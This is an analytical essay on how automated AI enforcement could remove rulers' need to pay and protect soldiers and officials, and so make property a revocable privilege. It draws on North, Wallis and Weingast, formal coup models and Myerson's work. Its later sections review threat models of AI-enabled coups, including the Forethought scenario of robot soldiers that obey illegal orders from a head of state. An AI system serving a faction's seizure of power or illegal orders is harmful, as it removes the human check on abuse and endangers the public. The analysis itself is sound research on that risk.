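# Automated enforcement and the end of rent-sharing with armed agents

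## Limited access orders, rents and impersonal rights

Automated enforcement is surveillance, policing, seizure or combat that AI systems and machines carry out, with few or no people able to refuse an order. If a single faction controlled such forces, it might no longer need the soldiers, police and commanders whom earlier rulers had to keep loyal with income and legal protection. Whether this would endanger property in general depends on how much general property rights exist because rulers needed that loyalty.

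The economists Douglass North and John Joseph Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast offer one explanation. *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (2006) sets out the main ideas, and *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) develops them at book length, with cases from the Aztec Empire to the eighteenth-century British Navy. The three present a conceptual framework without a formal model, and they say that their history illustrates the ideas but does not conclusively test them.

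### How rents keep armed people from fighting

*Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) argues that in most societies the capacity for violence is scattered through the population, and no one, including the state, has a monopoly on it. A theory of the state therefore has to explain how people who are able to fight one another come to stop. Many theories leave this out because they start from a ruler who already controls all the force in the country. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate violence, and the economist Mancur Olson modelled it as a "stationary bandit", a robber who settles down and taxes his victims instead of moving on.

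Suppose two armed leaders live near each other, each with some followers, and each is the other's biggest danger. If they agree to disarm, the first to put down his weapons risks death, so both stay armed and keep fighting. They could instead stay armed but divide the land, labour and trade between them, with each recognising the other's share. Land yields more in peace than in war, so each leader would then lose income by fighting. If that loss is large enough, each can see that the other does better by keeping the peace, and neither has to rely on the other's good character.

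Each leader stands to lose a rent, which is income above what a person or asset would earn in its next best use. North and colleagues give the example of a worker who would take a job at $10 an hour but not at $9.99, and who is paid $15. Her rent is $5 an hour. For an armed leader, the rent from peace is the difference between what his assets earn in peace and what they earn in war. Suppose a valley brings him 100 sacks of grain a year in peace and 40 in war. He might gain from a surprise attack on his neighbour this year, but he would lose 60 sacks in every later year of fighting.

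North and colleagues concede in a footnote that a leader who could be sure of facing no new rival would do better to crush the other leader, impose peace on both valleys and collect all the gains. But they say another specialist in violence always arises. They state this as a fact and don't argue for it.

The two leaders then extend the bargain to others. If they give one trader the exclusive right to trade across the border, he earns a rent because nobody may compete with him, and he now wants these particular leaders to stay in power. If they do the same with religion, land, justice and education, they create a coalition of elites who each have something to lose if it breaks up. A limited access order is a society that contains violence in this way, by reserving valuable activities for a coalition whose members share the rents. Rent-sharing is the part of this arrangement that gives armed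 agents (people or organisations able to use or withhold organised force) a continuing share of the rents, so that they gain more from peace than from fighting. North and colleagues also call this order the "natural state", because they regard it as the default. In 2009 they estimated that 85 percent of humanity lived in one.

The mechanism depends on excluding outsiders. If anyone could trade across the border, competition would eliminate the trader's rent and his reason to stay loyal. A larger coalition is more likely to survive, but each new member reduces the others' rents and weakens each member's threat to leave. The ruler keeps his promises because of that threat, so a coalition can grow too large for those promises to be credible.

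Each group's share of the rents also has to match its strength. When one group becomes more dangerous relative to the others, it asks for more, and if the bargaining fails, a coup or civil war may follow. North and colleagues list bad weather, economic cycles, foreign threats and new technology among the shocks that can upset the division.

### A licence and a company

Suppose only one firm in a country may import sugar, and the licence belongs to a general's cousin. He keeps it only while the president needs the general. If the general falls, the licence passes to a relative of some other powerful person, and no court will help the cousin. The licence is a personal privilege, a protection or income that depends on the holder's identity and the ruler's continued favour. The profit is a rent, since it exists only because other people may not import sugar.

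In Britain from 1844, by contrast, any group that wanted to form a corporation could file the right forms at a government office, and the state would recognise the company. The company's legal standing is an impersonal right, meaning that it holds for anyone in the legal category, regardless of who they are or whom they know. Such a company can also earn rents, for instance by inventing something, but other people can register companies and compete for them.

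An open access order is a society in which anyone may form economic and political organisations, and in which force is under consolidated political control. North and colleagues counted about 25 such countries, with 15 percent of the world's people. They consider organisations very important because people who already belong to a firm, a union or a party can react together when a government breaks the rules, which scattered individuals mostly can't do. In the figures they cite, countries with incomes below $2,000 a head had on average 30 formal trade and business associations, and countries above $20,000 had 1,106. This is only a correlation, and rich countries can afford more associations of every sort. The army and police in an open access order are powerful and unified, but they are supposed to be restrained because a party needs broad economic and social support to stay in office, and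 loses it by turning force on the public.

### The doorstep conditions

Nobody jumps from the sugar licence to the company register in one go. In the account that North and colleagues give, powerful people first start to deal with one another under general rules, and only later do those rules reach everyone else. Three "doorstep conditions" make the first step possible:

1. Rule of law for elites.
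2. Organisations that outlive their members, including the state itself.
3. Consolidated political control of the military.

Rule of law for elites means courts whose decisions bind the powerful and don't favour one of them over another. It can coexist with very unequal treatment of everyone else. English land law is the main example. Henry I promised at his coronation in 1100 that a tenant's heirs could take up their inheritance after a just payment. Yet as late as the sixteenth century a lord's hold on a manor still depended partly on his strength, and North and colleagues date the rule of law for elite land only from an act of 1660. Once all landowners hold the same right, each has a reason to defend the others, since a ruling against one sets a precedent against all. The general's cousin has no such allies, and his rivals would be glad to see him lose the licence.

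The second condition concerns how long organisations last. Unlike a partnership, a corporation survives the death of a member. But it is only as durable as the state that recognises it, and a king who can ignore his predecessor's debts can also ignore his predecessor's charters. Roman law recognised cities and associations as legal persons, but the emperor stood above the law and could dissolve any of them.

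The supply of the British Navy illustrates the change. In 1665 the navy owed Denis Gauden, the official who fed its crews, about £426,000. Gauden had personally arranged credit to buy provisions, and suppliers were paid through their connection with him. Later the navy paid in bills that suppliers could sell at once on a financial market, so connections in the navy office mattered less. Several large firms competed for contracts, quality rose and costs fell. Around 1700 no navy could keep a large fleet at sea for much more than a month. Half a century later, during the Seven Years' War, a British fleet blockaded France for six months without a break.

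North and colleagues find political control of the military the hardest condition to define and think it the hardest to reach. A single organisation must hold all the military force, and it must answer to civilian authorities. They suggest some tests: a government should not need the army's active support to stay in office, serving officers should not sit in the legislature or the cabinet, the armed forces should not buy and sell major economic assets on their own authority, and soldiers should not choose their own high command. Many countries, perhaps most, fail these tests. Political control matters for property because, where several generals have armies, a merchant needs one of them as a protector in case war breaks out, and a contract with a merchant under another general may be worthless if it does. With only one army, under political control, he can deal with strangers.

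### Why privileged people let others in

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites share power when they fear losing more in a revolution. North and colleagues doubt that elites are united enough to make that decision. In their account, access widens in small steps that each benefit elites, and the widening is sometimes unintended. In the 1810s Massachusetts taxed the capital of banks, intending to protect the banks in which the state held shares. The tax soon brought in more than the dividends, so the state sold its shares and let new banks open. By the early 1830s, North and colleagues report, the tax supplied more than half of the state's revenue.

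Corporations had a similar history. The first were monopolies for favourites, such as the company of aristocrats that controlled England's trade with Russia. But once lawyers and judges knew how to handle a corporation, a legislature could change the economy just by issuing more charters. Roughly two hundred businesses incorporated in the United States between 1776 and 1800, and in 1997 the country had 4.7 million corporations.

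War could have the same effect. North and colleagues suggest that when military technology requires mass participation, rulers have a reason to widen political access for soldiers, and they mention the hoplites, the citizen infantry of ancient Greece. This is the part of the theory that automated forces would most clearly reverse, though North and colleagues discuss it in only a few lines.

Impersonal rights are not permanent. Britain, France and the United States each took about fifty years to complete the final transition, or somewhat longer in the French case, after centuries of preparation. But when one faction in a limited access order gains strength, the coalition may turn rights back into privileges to buy it off. North and colleagues describe a related regression in Nazi Germany, where the regime forced independent organisations to align with the state.

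Gray (2015), in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development*, objects that the framework uses the competitive market as the standard for all societies, does not clearly distinguish threatened from actual violence, and treats ordinary people almost entirely as followers of elites. She also criticises it for leaving out colonial conquest and the international system. A review published by NCID, a development research centre at the University of Navarra, similarly calls for more on globalisation and powerful foreign states.

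### Who controls a consolidated army

The third doorstep condition, consolidated control of the military, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory. In a limited access order, armed groups keep their promises to one another because each could fight back, and consolidation removes that threat. North and colleagues write that a faction holding all the force could take the whole surplus, so factions without soldiers have every reason to arm themselves, and a coalition will seldom let one faction gain that much control. If one does seize the military, they expect a short-lived tyranny. The Soviet Union, which they name as a rare limited access order with consolidated control, lasted about seventy years. It shows at least that consolidation alone does not produce impersonal rights.

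On this account, there must also be civilian organisations strong enough to discipline an army without having one of their own. In the European cases, commanders decided how to fight, while a separate body whose consent the ruler needed decided when to fight and how much to spend. An army that turned on the people who financed and fed it would risk its own pay and provisions.

The theory takes a further restraint for granted, which is that the thousands of people an army depends on can refuse to cooperate. A political authority controlled each consolidated army in this history through officers who passed orders on, soldiers who carried them out, contractors who delivered the beef and lenders who bought the bills, and any of these groups could have stopped. North and colleagues had no reason to list this restraint as a fourth condition, since no army had ever existed without it.

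The safety of concentrated force rests on three assumptions: that new armed rivals always appear, that factions without weapons can get them, and that an army needs the cooperation of its own members and of the civilians who supply it. Some of these assumptions might fail for a controlling faction, meaning the person or small group whose orders automated forces obey, while others still held. Even if the faction still depended on somebody, that would not determine whether everyone else's property was secure. In the sugar example, the president depends heavily on his general, but this only leads him to grant a licence to the general's cousin.

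## Why rulers share income and rights with the people who carry weapons

A ruler who depends on armed people has to make obedience worth more to them than a coup. He also has to convince them that he will keep paying once the danger has passed. He can make obedience worthwhile with money, but a promise of money isn't enough to convince them that the payments will continue, so soldiers and courtiers come to acquire rights as well as wages.

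### What loyalty costs

This small model illustrates what the ruler has to pay, and its numbers are not estimates for any country. The ruler collects revenue R each year and employs N armed agents. A plot against him needs a fraction q of the agents. It succeeds with probability p, in which case the plotters divide R equally. If it fails, each plotter loses c, through prison, exile or worse. The plotters need everyone they approach, so an agent who refuses stops the plot and keeps his wage w.

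A plotter can expect pR/(qN) from success, less (1 − p)c from failure. He therefore stays loyal if

w ≥ pR/(qN) − (1 − p)c

The right-hand side is his loyalty pay, the least an armed agent must receive to prefer obedience to joining a plot.

If R = 1,000, N = 10,000, q = 0.5, p = 0.2 and c = 0.02, the plot needs 5,000 people. Success would bring each of them 0.2, so a one-in-five chance of success is worth 0.04. Subtracting the expected punishment of 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 leaves loyalty pay of 0.024 per person. For the whole force, that is 240, or 24 percent of revenue. The table changes one number at a time.

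| Change from the baseline | Pay per agent | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 240 | 24% |
| No punishment (c = 0) | 0.040 | 400 | 40% |
| Harsher punishment (c = 0.05) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Plots succeed more often (p = 0.4) | 0.068 | 680 | 68% |
| A quarter of the force is enough (q = 0.25) | 0.064 | 640 | 64% |
| A tenth of the force is enough (q = 0.1) | 0.184 | 1,840 | 184% |
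| The force is twice as large (N = 20,000) | 0.004 | 80 | 8% |

If punishment is harsh enough, the ruler doesn't have to pay soldiers for their loyalty, though they still need something to live on. When a tenth of the force can seize power, the ruler can't afford to pay everyone enough to keep them loyal. He would have to pay the dangerous units more than the rest, or arrange the force so that no tenth of it can act alone.

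In the last row, a larger army is cheaper to keep loyal because more plotters would have to share the same prize, while each would still risk the same punishment. Loyalty is expensive when a small group could take everything. The model leaves out conviction, habit and ethnic loyalty, any of which might keep a badly paid soldier obedient or turn a well-paid one against the ruler.

### Published models of the bargain

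Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, derive a similar wage in a model with a rich elite, a poorer majority and an army. In the basic version, the country needs no army for national defence, so soldiers serve only to keep the majority out of power. The elite can accept democracy and have no army, build an army and pay it enough to prevent coups, or build an army, pay it less and risk a coup. It tends to build an army when inequality is high and repression is likely to work, and otherwise chooses democracy. Under some conditions, it knowingly pays the army too little to prevent a coup.

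The wage that prevents a coup is β[γM + (1 − γ)L], where M is a soldier's yearly income under military rule, L is what an ordinary worker receives in a democracy, γ is the chance that a coup succeeds, and β is the value today of one unit of income next year. A failed coup leads to democracy and sends the soldiers back to ordinary work, with no further punishment. With the invented values M = 10, L = 2, γ = 0.2 and β = 0.95, the elite must pay each soldier 3.42 a year.

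If repression fails, a new democracy inherits the same army. Voters have no use for these soldiers and will disband them as soon as they can, which in the model takes one period. The soldiers know this, so they want immediate compensation for all the income they will lose. With the same numbers, they would have to receive 30.4 in that single year. But M, the most a military government could extract from the economy for each soldier, is only 10. The new democracy can't pay, so the army attempts a coup, even though the fighting destroys output and a believable promise of future wages would have left both sides better off.

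A soldier who expects to keep his job accepts about a ninth of what he would demand if he expected to lose it, so a ruler saves a great deal if soldiers believe his promise to keep them on. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a foreign threat can help a new democracy survive, because voters who need the army for defence have a reason to keep their promises to it.

*Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) models a similar problem with fewer actors. A civilian government decides how strong an army to build, knowing that a strong one may turn on it. The model has two periods and no citizens who can revolt, according to a summary in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie, 2014). If the government can commit to a high wage in the second period, it pays one. If it can't, it keeps the army small, which leaves it safe only as long as it has no strong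 enemies.

The political scientist Milan Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013) models a dictator who faces a threat of uncertain size and gives the military resources to defeat it. This creates a moral hazard, because the soldiers can use those resources for their own ends. In Knowt's study notes on the model, an army whose resources equal the threat wins half the time, and one with three times as much wins three-quarters of the time. The government also agrees to give up its preferred policy in some circumstances, so part of the army's reward is influence. According to Amegashie's account of the main result, the military sometimes stages a coup if the threat is large enough, which is also when the dictator most needs soldiers.

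*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) disputes that last step. Officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so a grave threat makes a coup less attractive. If the ruler knows how severe the threat is, he can find a mixture of benefits and constraints that keeps the army loyal at every level of danger. In the loyalty-pay example, the ruler's bill would fall from 240 to 40 if the plotters expected an invader to take half of the revenue from them.

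All of these wages buy abstention from a coup. Amegashie points out that a ruler may also need soldiers to fight for him when citizens revolt, and that this has a separate price. In his model fighting is costly for the army but lowers the chance that the revolt succeeds. Put simply, soldiers will fight if

(reduction in the chance of a successful revolt) × (what they would lose if the ruler fell) ≥ cost of fighting

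If soldiers' help lowers the chance of a successful revolt from 60 to 20 percent, and they lose 2 by fighting, they will fight only if they stand to lose at least 5 from the ruler's fall. If they are weaker and can lower the chance only to 50 percent, they must stand to lose at least 20. Amegashie therefore finds that a weak army can be more expensive for a ruler than a strong one. He cites Egypt in 2011 as a case in which the army was unlikely to remove the president on its own initiative but would not use force against the crowds.

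### Whether peace really pays better

North and colleagues assume that armed people will want to be in the ruling coalition. The historian Bas van Bavel and two colleagues at Utrecht University tested this assumption with a formal model in *Understanding the economics of limited access orders* (van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw, 2016). In the model, everyone who can organise large-scale violence chooses between joining the coalition and working alone as a warlord. The coalition taxes the production it controls, but only moderately, because producers work less when they expect to lose what they produce. A warlord has no secure territory, so he takes everything he can reach. Coalition members have the advantage of fighting together. People change sides until both occupations pay the same.

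With 100 armed specialists and the paper's parameters, the coalition's best tax rate is 40 percent and about 39 specialists join. If production becomes more responsive to effort, moderation is more rewarding and the best tax rate falls to 20 percent. The coalition then shrinks to about 14 members under the published formula, because a low tax also enriches the warlords, who seize the whole of a larger harvest. If coalition members instead become twice as good at cooperating, their number rises from 39 to 72.

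Prosperity alone can thus break up a coalition, so rulers need some way to hold it together besides having more to share. But the model covers a single period, so it leaves out the future income that kept the two leaders from fighting in North and colleagues' account. Van Bavel and colleagues therefore show that the rents from peace may not be enough to hold a coalition together, but not that armed people with longer horizons would make the same choice.

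### Why a ruler lets his supporters combine against him

The loyalty-pay formula assumes that the agent believes he will receive w. But a new ruler has every reason to promise it before the battle and little reason to pay it afterwards. Myerson (2008) models this temptation in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, which describes an island whose ruler collects a steady income. Challengers arrive at random, and each time the ruler must win a battle with the help of his captains, for whom fighting is a burden. Between battles he can govern without them. Myerson justifies this by arguing that people follow a recognised ruler's decisions because each expects the others to, as when two peasants want the same field and both accept the ruler's word on whose it is.

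A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability

n^s / (n^s + m^s)

where s measures how much numbers matter. In Myerson's example the island yields 90 a year, a challenger comes every five years on average, fighting costs a captain 5, income loses 5 percent of its value for each year of delay, and s is 1.5. When leaders are free to choose the size of their following, each ends up with 30 captains and an even chance of winning. A captain will take that risk only for an income of at least 2.5 a year. Thirty of them cost 75, or 83 percent of the revenue.

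This is far more than the 24 percent in the simple plot model, where the ruler only has to beat a conspiracy's offer. Here rival leaders compete for power, and each tries to gather enough captains to win. Neither figure is a measurement, but the gap between them shows how much the size of the share depends on what the ruler fears.

The ruler would gain by breaking his promise to pay the captains 75 a year. On Myerson's formulas, if he pays them and keeps the remaining 15 a year, he can expect a total of 100, after allowing for delay and the chance of defeat. If he pays nobody and keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger removes him, he can expect 360. The threat that supporters will desert him next time is therefore too weak to stop him from cheating. The captains can work this out beforehand, so they don't fight for him.

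Myerson's worst case is an absolute ruler, who deals with each supporter separately. If he cheats one captain, that captain leaves, but the others never hear about it and keep serving, so the ruler can then cheat another. In Myerson's example, even on the eve of a battle the ruler would prefer about 21 captains at the agreed wage to the 30 he promised. The captains suspect this and want more pay, because a smaller force is more likely to lose. Once rivals have more than about 12 captains each, an absolute ruler in the example can't recruit anyone.

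The remedy is a court, where the supporters meet regularly. If the ruler cheats one of them, the rest find out, perhaps just by noticing his absence. They have no reason to complain falsely, since they would lose their own incomes if they brought down a ruler who pays them. In what Myerson calls a weak court, they can only refuse to fight when the next challenger comes, and this is enough to sustain a force against rivals with up to about 16 captains. A strong court can remove the ruler immediately, so its members can trust him even when rivals have as many as 38 captains. The ruler therefore gains by giving his supporters the power to remove him, because he could not have hired them without it.

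The captains have obtained something between a personal privilege and an impersonal right. Their income no longer depends on the ruler's favour alone, since he can't quietly withdraw it from one of them, but it still depends on who they are. Myerson calls this arrangement a "personal constitution". *Accessing the State*, which models an autocrat's choice of how far to accept constraints, similarly treats rules on succession and appointments as a way of giving other members of the elite real power. A rule that left every office in the hands of the ruler's dependants would give them much less.

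Myerson's results depend heavily on two of his assumptions. The first is that numbers matter in battle. If s falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so that extra captains add less to the chance of winning, the supporters' share of revenue in his formula falls from 83 percent to 36 percent. The second is that every ruler will eventually face a challenge in which he needs people who fight willingly.

Ivan the Terrible and Stalin are awkward cases for the theory, since both abused their own courtiers and kept power. Myerson replies that a tyrant can spread so much suspicion that his supporters no longer dare to act together, and that people who expected this would never have helped him gain power. Such regimes must therefore begin with a mistake by their early supporters. He adds that the Soviet party elite obtained secure privileges after Stalin's death, which is closer to what the model predicts. This defence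 is reasonable, but it implies that a ruler can dismantle his court after winning, and that supporters are protected only while they can still talk to one another.

### Officials who can refuse

The economic historian Avner Greif extends the argument from soldiers to everyone who carries out a ruler's decisions. In *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity*, González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008) start from the fact that a ruler can do very little without administrators, their term for the armies, tax collectors, feudal lords, self-governing towns or clans he relies on. Administrators who defy the ruler are harder to punish than ordinary citizens, because their defiance weakens the state that would have to punish them. They can therefore bargain for rights and block changes that would make them less necessary. Dragu and Polborn (2013) formally model a related idea, in which legal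 limits on the ruler hold because officials stall.

Venice is the main example. Its free men elected a doge for life, who had full authority on paper. In practice a few great clans limited him because they had their own administrative power. Doges who wanted to become dictators usually tried to neutralise these clans first, and all of them failed. A reform in 1143 gave the leading families a formal council. In 1171 the Byzantine Empire imprisoned thousands of Venetians, the doge failed to free them, and an assassin killed him. The assembly then authorised a Great Council, from which a smaller body chose later doges. The leading families also limited one another. Officers served short terms, committees chosen by lot nominated candidates for important posts, and no family could have more than one member on each committee.

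England followed a similar pattern, according to González de Lara and colleagues. The crown relied on nobles for soldiers, money and courts, and the nobles had a council. Towns grew more important to the administration, and in 1295 Edward I summoned them to Parliament. Land prices and interest rates hardly reacted to the seventeenth-century civil war, which suggests to González de Lara and colleagues that landowners already felt safe, since they had power whichever side won. This is evidence against a rival explanation of English liberty, that citizens wrote down limits on the crown in that century so that they could recognise abuses and resist them together.

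The evidence for this argument is limited. González de Lara and colleagues chose Venice and England because constitutional government lasted longest there in the West, so the two cases can't show how often administrators were powerful but constitutional government did not follow. Still, unlike a theory of soldiers' pay, the argument explains why a ruler may have to respect the property of unarmed clerks and tax collectors, since the state stops working without them.

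### From the supporters' rights to everyone's

The ruler does not need the goodwill of the general population in any of these models. In the loyalty-pay example, if he doubles his revenue to 2,000 by confiscating the property of people outside the force, with no loss of production, the prize for plotters also doubles and his loyalty bill rises from 240 to 640. But he now keeps 1,360, up from 760. Having to pay the soldiers does not stop him from robbing everyone else, and the soldiers receive part of the proceeds.

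In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, when soldiers rule, they tax at the rate that raises the most revenue, spend nothing on public goods and divide the money among themselves. Guimaraes (2016) assumes that people are all alike before anyone takes power, so successful rebels have the same aims and constraints as the army they replace. Myerson says that if courtiers regard some group as alien, the ruler can cheat its members without losing anyone's trust.

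Rights have often extended only to the ruling group. By the end of the thirteenth century, membership of Venice's Great Council had become hereditary, and the council used its control of overseas trade to enrich its members. Poland-Lithuania had a constitutional monarchy in which the king could not override the nobles, who used their position to impose serfdom. In England, González de Lara and colleagues write, some of the worst abuses of property came after the revolution of 1688, because Parliament now represented the people with administrative power and could act more effectively against those without it. *The Impact of Administrative Power on Political and Economic Developments*, Greif's own longer treatment, describes constitutional government as an equilibrium among the powerful and contrasts this with the usual view that it protects the weak.

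These theories therefore explain the rule of law for elites, one of the doorstep conditions, much better than they explain what comes after it. González de Lara and colleagues admit that they have no theory of when powerful administrators will extend rights to others. Several suggestions about how this might happen each depend on particular circumstances.

A ruler may need to reassure supporters who don't trust one another. Myerson traces the growth of English common law around 1160 to Henry II's need to treat former followers of both sides in a civil war equally. A rule that names no faction helps with this. Once courts apply it, other people can start to claim its protection, though nothing in Myerson's model requires the ruler to let them.

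Myerson's model also helps explain the link North and colleagues draw between mass warfare and wider political access. In the model, people will not make sacrifices for a regime unless they can enforce a later reward. Venice fits this in part. Its great families still needed ordinary men for the fleet, and for a time they organised overseas trade so that all Venetians gained from it. This protects ordinary people only to the extent that rulers need recruits. Myerson also finds that an egalitarian oligarchy prefers fewer captains than a monarch would (18 rather than 30 in his example), since each newcomer takes an equal share.

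Supporters might come to treat a breach of general law as if the ruler had cheated one of them. A leader who has always promised to obey the constitution would then lose their trust by violating it, even if the victim was a stranger. In Myerson's view, written constitutions get their force this way, and they are weaker in new democracies because politicians there may have built their following by violence or corruption. This is the strongest link between supporters' rights and everyone's, but it depends on supporters expecting one another to react this way. They could just as well have come to expect a reaction only when the ruler cheats a supporter.

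Van Bavel and colleagues describe a route that hardly involves the ruler's supporters. From the eleventh century onwards, craftsmen, merchants and peasants in western Europe founded thousands of guilds, town governments and village associations. These bodies bargained over taxes and organised strikes and boycotts, and in the model they shield part of production from everyone who lives by force. Up to a point the armed elite also gains, because people who feel safer produce more. Beyond that point it loses, and the producers need some means of keeping what they have. In 1302 a Flemish army of guild, town and village militias defeated the French king's coalition, including 2,500 knights, at the Battle of the Golden Spurs, and towns across the Low Countries became more independent. From the fifteenth century, princes could afford ever larger forces, and the new military technology of the sixteenth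 and seventeenth centuries favoured whoever could pay for it. Most of these organisations lost their independence from the state.

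## How automated enforcement could end that bargain

A prince who could afford a large army no longer needed the town militias, but he still needed the soldiers he was paying. A faction with automated forces might not need soldiers either. That would clearly threaten soldiers' incomes, but it would threaten everyone's property only if several other things were also true. The strongest version of the argument has seven premises:

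1. Rulers give armed agents rents and legal protection because those agents can overthrow them, let someone else overthrow them, or refuse orders.
2. The same agents help to keep other people's property safe. Seizure on a large scale takes many hands, and some of the people who would have to carry it out will refuse, especially if their own families stand to lose.
3. Automated enforcement can do the surveillance, policing, seizure and combat for which rulers now need those agents.
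4. The machines obey the controlling faction, and nobody else can stop or redirect them.
5. The faction reaches this position before the people it is replacing act against it.
6. It does not come to depend on anyone else who is able and willing to insist on secure property for people in general.
7. It would gain by taking at least some people's property, and neither the loss of production nor its own principles would reliably stop it.

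People in general would therefore hold their property as a personal privilege instead of an impersonal right, and would keep it only as long as the faction chose to let them.

The conclusion is about the security of property and does not predict mass confiscation. A faction might leave every house alone for fifty years. But a bank considering a thirty-year mortgage would have to ask what the faction might want in year twenty, and no court could answer that question.

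The premise about refusal describes what keeps property safe today. A claim about how property rights began would not be enough, because rights can outlive their causes. English landowners stopped owing the king knights centuries ago and still have their land. The argument also relies more on refusal than on pay. A ruler who has to pay his soldiers can still rob everyone else, but soldiers who refuse to evict their relatives might stop him.

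### Versions about coups and oppression

Heather Roff came closest to the argument about rents in a 2016 essay on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. She starts from the theory of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues that a leader survives by supplying goods to a "winning coalition", the supporters whose backing he needs. She argues that autonomous weapons linked to face recognition and to records of people's movements and online activity would let him frighten those supporters instead. He would not have to share rents with the weapons or raise their pay. Roff expects governments that can't build such weapons to buy them, openly or on a black market.

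One objection is that leaders need large bureaucracies, and bureaucrats want something in return. Roff replies that every earlier system of terror relied on corruptible and fickle people, so the past is a poor guide to a system that doesn't rely on them. This is fair, but it also means nobody has evidence that such a system would work. She concedes that people might eventually rise up against it, and thinks the outcome would depend on the regime's technology and on whether it had oil money or foreign aid.

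A reader's comment below the essay describes a nearer possibility, in which riot-control robots still need human supervisors. The ruler would need far fewer people, and they could work unarmed in a handful of buildings and leave a digital record of everything they did, so a small number of armed loyalists could control them. Robots could also use less lethal force, since there would be no officers to protect, and a crackdown would produce fewer of the shocking scenes that rally opposition.

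*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two checks that police and soldiers place on a government. If the government antagonises them, or badly harms the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand by while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both checks, and better surveillance to make protests easier to prevent.

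Where soldiers come from affects how secure property is. If most families have someone in uniform, a general seizure of farms or savings would hit the soldiers' own relatives. A force recruited from a single region or sect gives everyone else less of this protection, and an automated force gives none because machines have no relatives.

Kulveit and colleagues also compare automated states with rentier states, which rely more on oil or similar income than on taxes. Rentier states need their citizens less, but they still spend part of that income buying the loyalty of elites and the army. An automated force might remove that expense as well.

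*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest treatment of the premise that the machines obey one faction. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, whereas an AI workforce could be loyal to a single person. They don't expect this to happen by default, since public scrutiny would push designers to make military and government systems follow the law. But in one of their scenarios, tension with a foreign rival leads a country to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Strikes would have little effect if AI could do the strikers' work, and the leader could later replace even the allies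 who had helped him take power. All of this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocracies can't be more repressive than the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He argues that democracies' safeguards against turning the army on the population can also fail if an operation needs hardly any people. He still wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, within limits, and he lists AI companies such as his own among the actors to worry about.

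In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance, roughly, that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes in which only the leader of an AI company takes power add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model, so they are one person's considered opinion.

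### From coups to property

Apart from Roff's remark about rents, these arguments are about who governs and how brutally. Kulveit and colleagues mention the seizure of property only in passing. A coup doesn't determine what happens to property, since a dictator who wants investment may protect it well and an elected government may confiscate it. Extending these arguments to property requires a reason to think that ordinary owners were relying on the people whom the machines replace.

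Suppose a government decides to take 10,000 farms. Clerks have to change the land register, police have to remove the families, and soldiers have to stand ready in case the villages resist. If each eviction takes five officers two days, the police work alone takes 100,000 working days, and many of those officers may have grown up on similar farms. Some will warn the owners, some will lose the paperwork, and a few will refuse. The government can overcome this, as many have, but it has to pay for cooperation or recruit people who dislike the farmers.

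With automated enforcement, the government could change the register with one command and send machines to carry out the evictions. But someone would still have to grow the food. In the model by van Bavel and colleagues, a ruler who lives on what farmers produce loses revenue if he takes too much. That would still be true if his army never refused an order.

Automating force therefore isn't enough. The faction also needs income that doesn't depend on the work of the people it robs, such as income from oil or machines. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that if AI systems produced most of a country's output, taxes would come mainly from the profits of those systems, and the state would have less reason to care whether its citizens were productive. They also expect AI systems to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. That would give a faction a motive to take property that AI systems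 can use, such as a field next to a power station.

A faction could also be satisfied with the income it has. The argument would still hold, because it concerns what owners can rely on, but the practical danger would be much smaller.

### Watching subordinates and replacing them

In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a Russian television channel, burst onto the set of the evening news with a handwritten sign against the invasion of Ukraine. *The AI Autocrat*, by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), opens with her protest and contrasts it with remarks that Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, made in October 2024. Simonyan said that some of RT's anchors do not exist, that they need no salary, and that the police will never search their homes. Artificial anchors also can't protest on air as Ovsyannikova did.

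A ruler can use AI to watch unreliable subordinates more closely (monitoring) or to replace them (substitution). Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains why both appeal to dictators. The general who wins wars is also the one best placed to lead a coup, so dictators often prefer loyal mediocrities and put up with bad government. If AI made able subordinates easy to watch, or unnecessary, a dictator could have a competent state without that danger.

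In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are plans, and they concern civilian offices more than armies. Gunitsky and Schneier also doubt that a dictator can escape dependence on other people this way, since he would come to rely on the engineers who run the systems.

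Automated enforcement can weaken a soldier's bargaining position by monitoring him or by replacing him. A monitored soldier still has his rifle and can still refuse to fire, but plotting or shirking is riskier for him, so the ruler may be able to keep him for less pay. A soldier replaced by a machine may still be able to cause trouble, but he has no work left to withhold, so the ruler no longer has to pay him for it.

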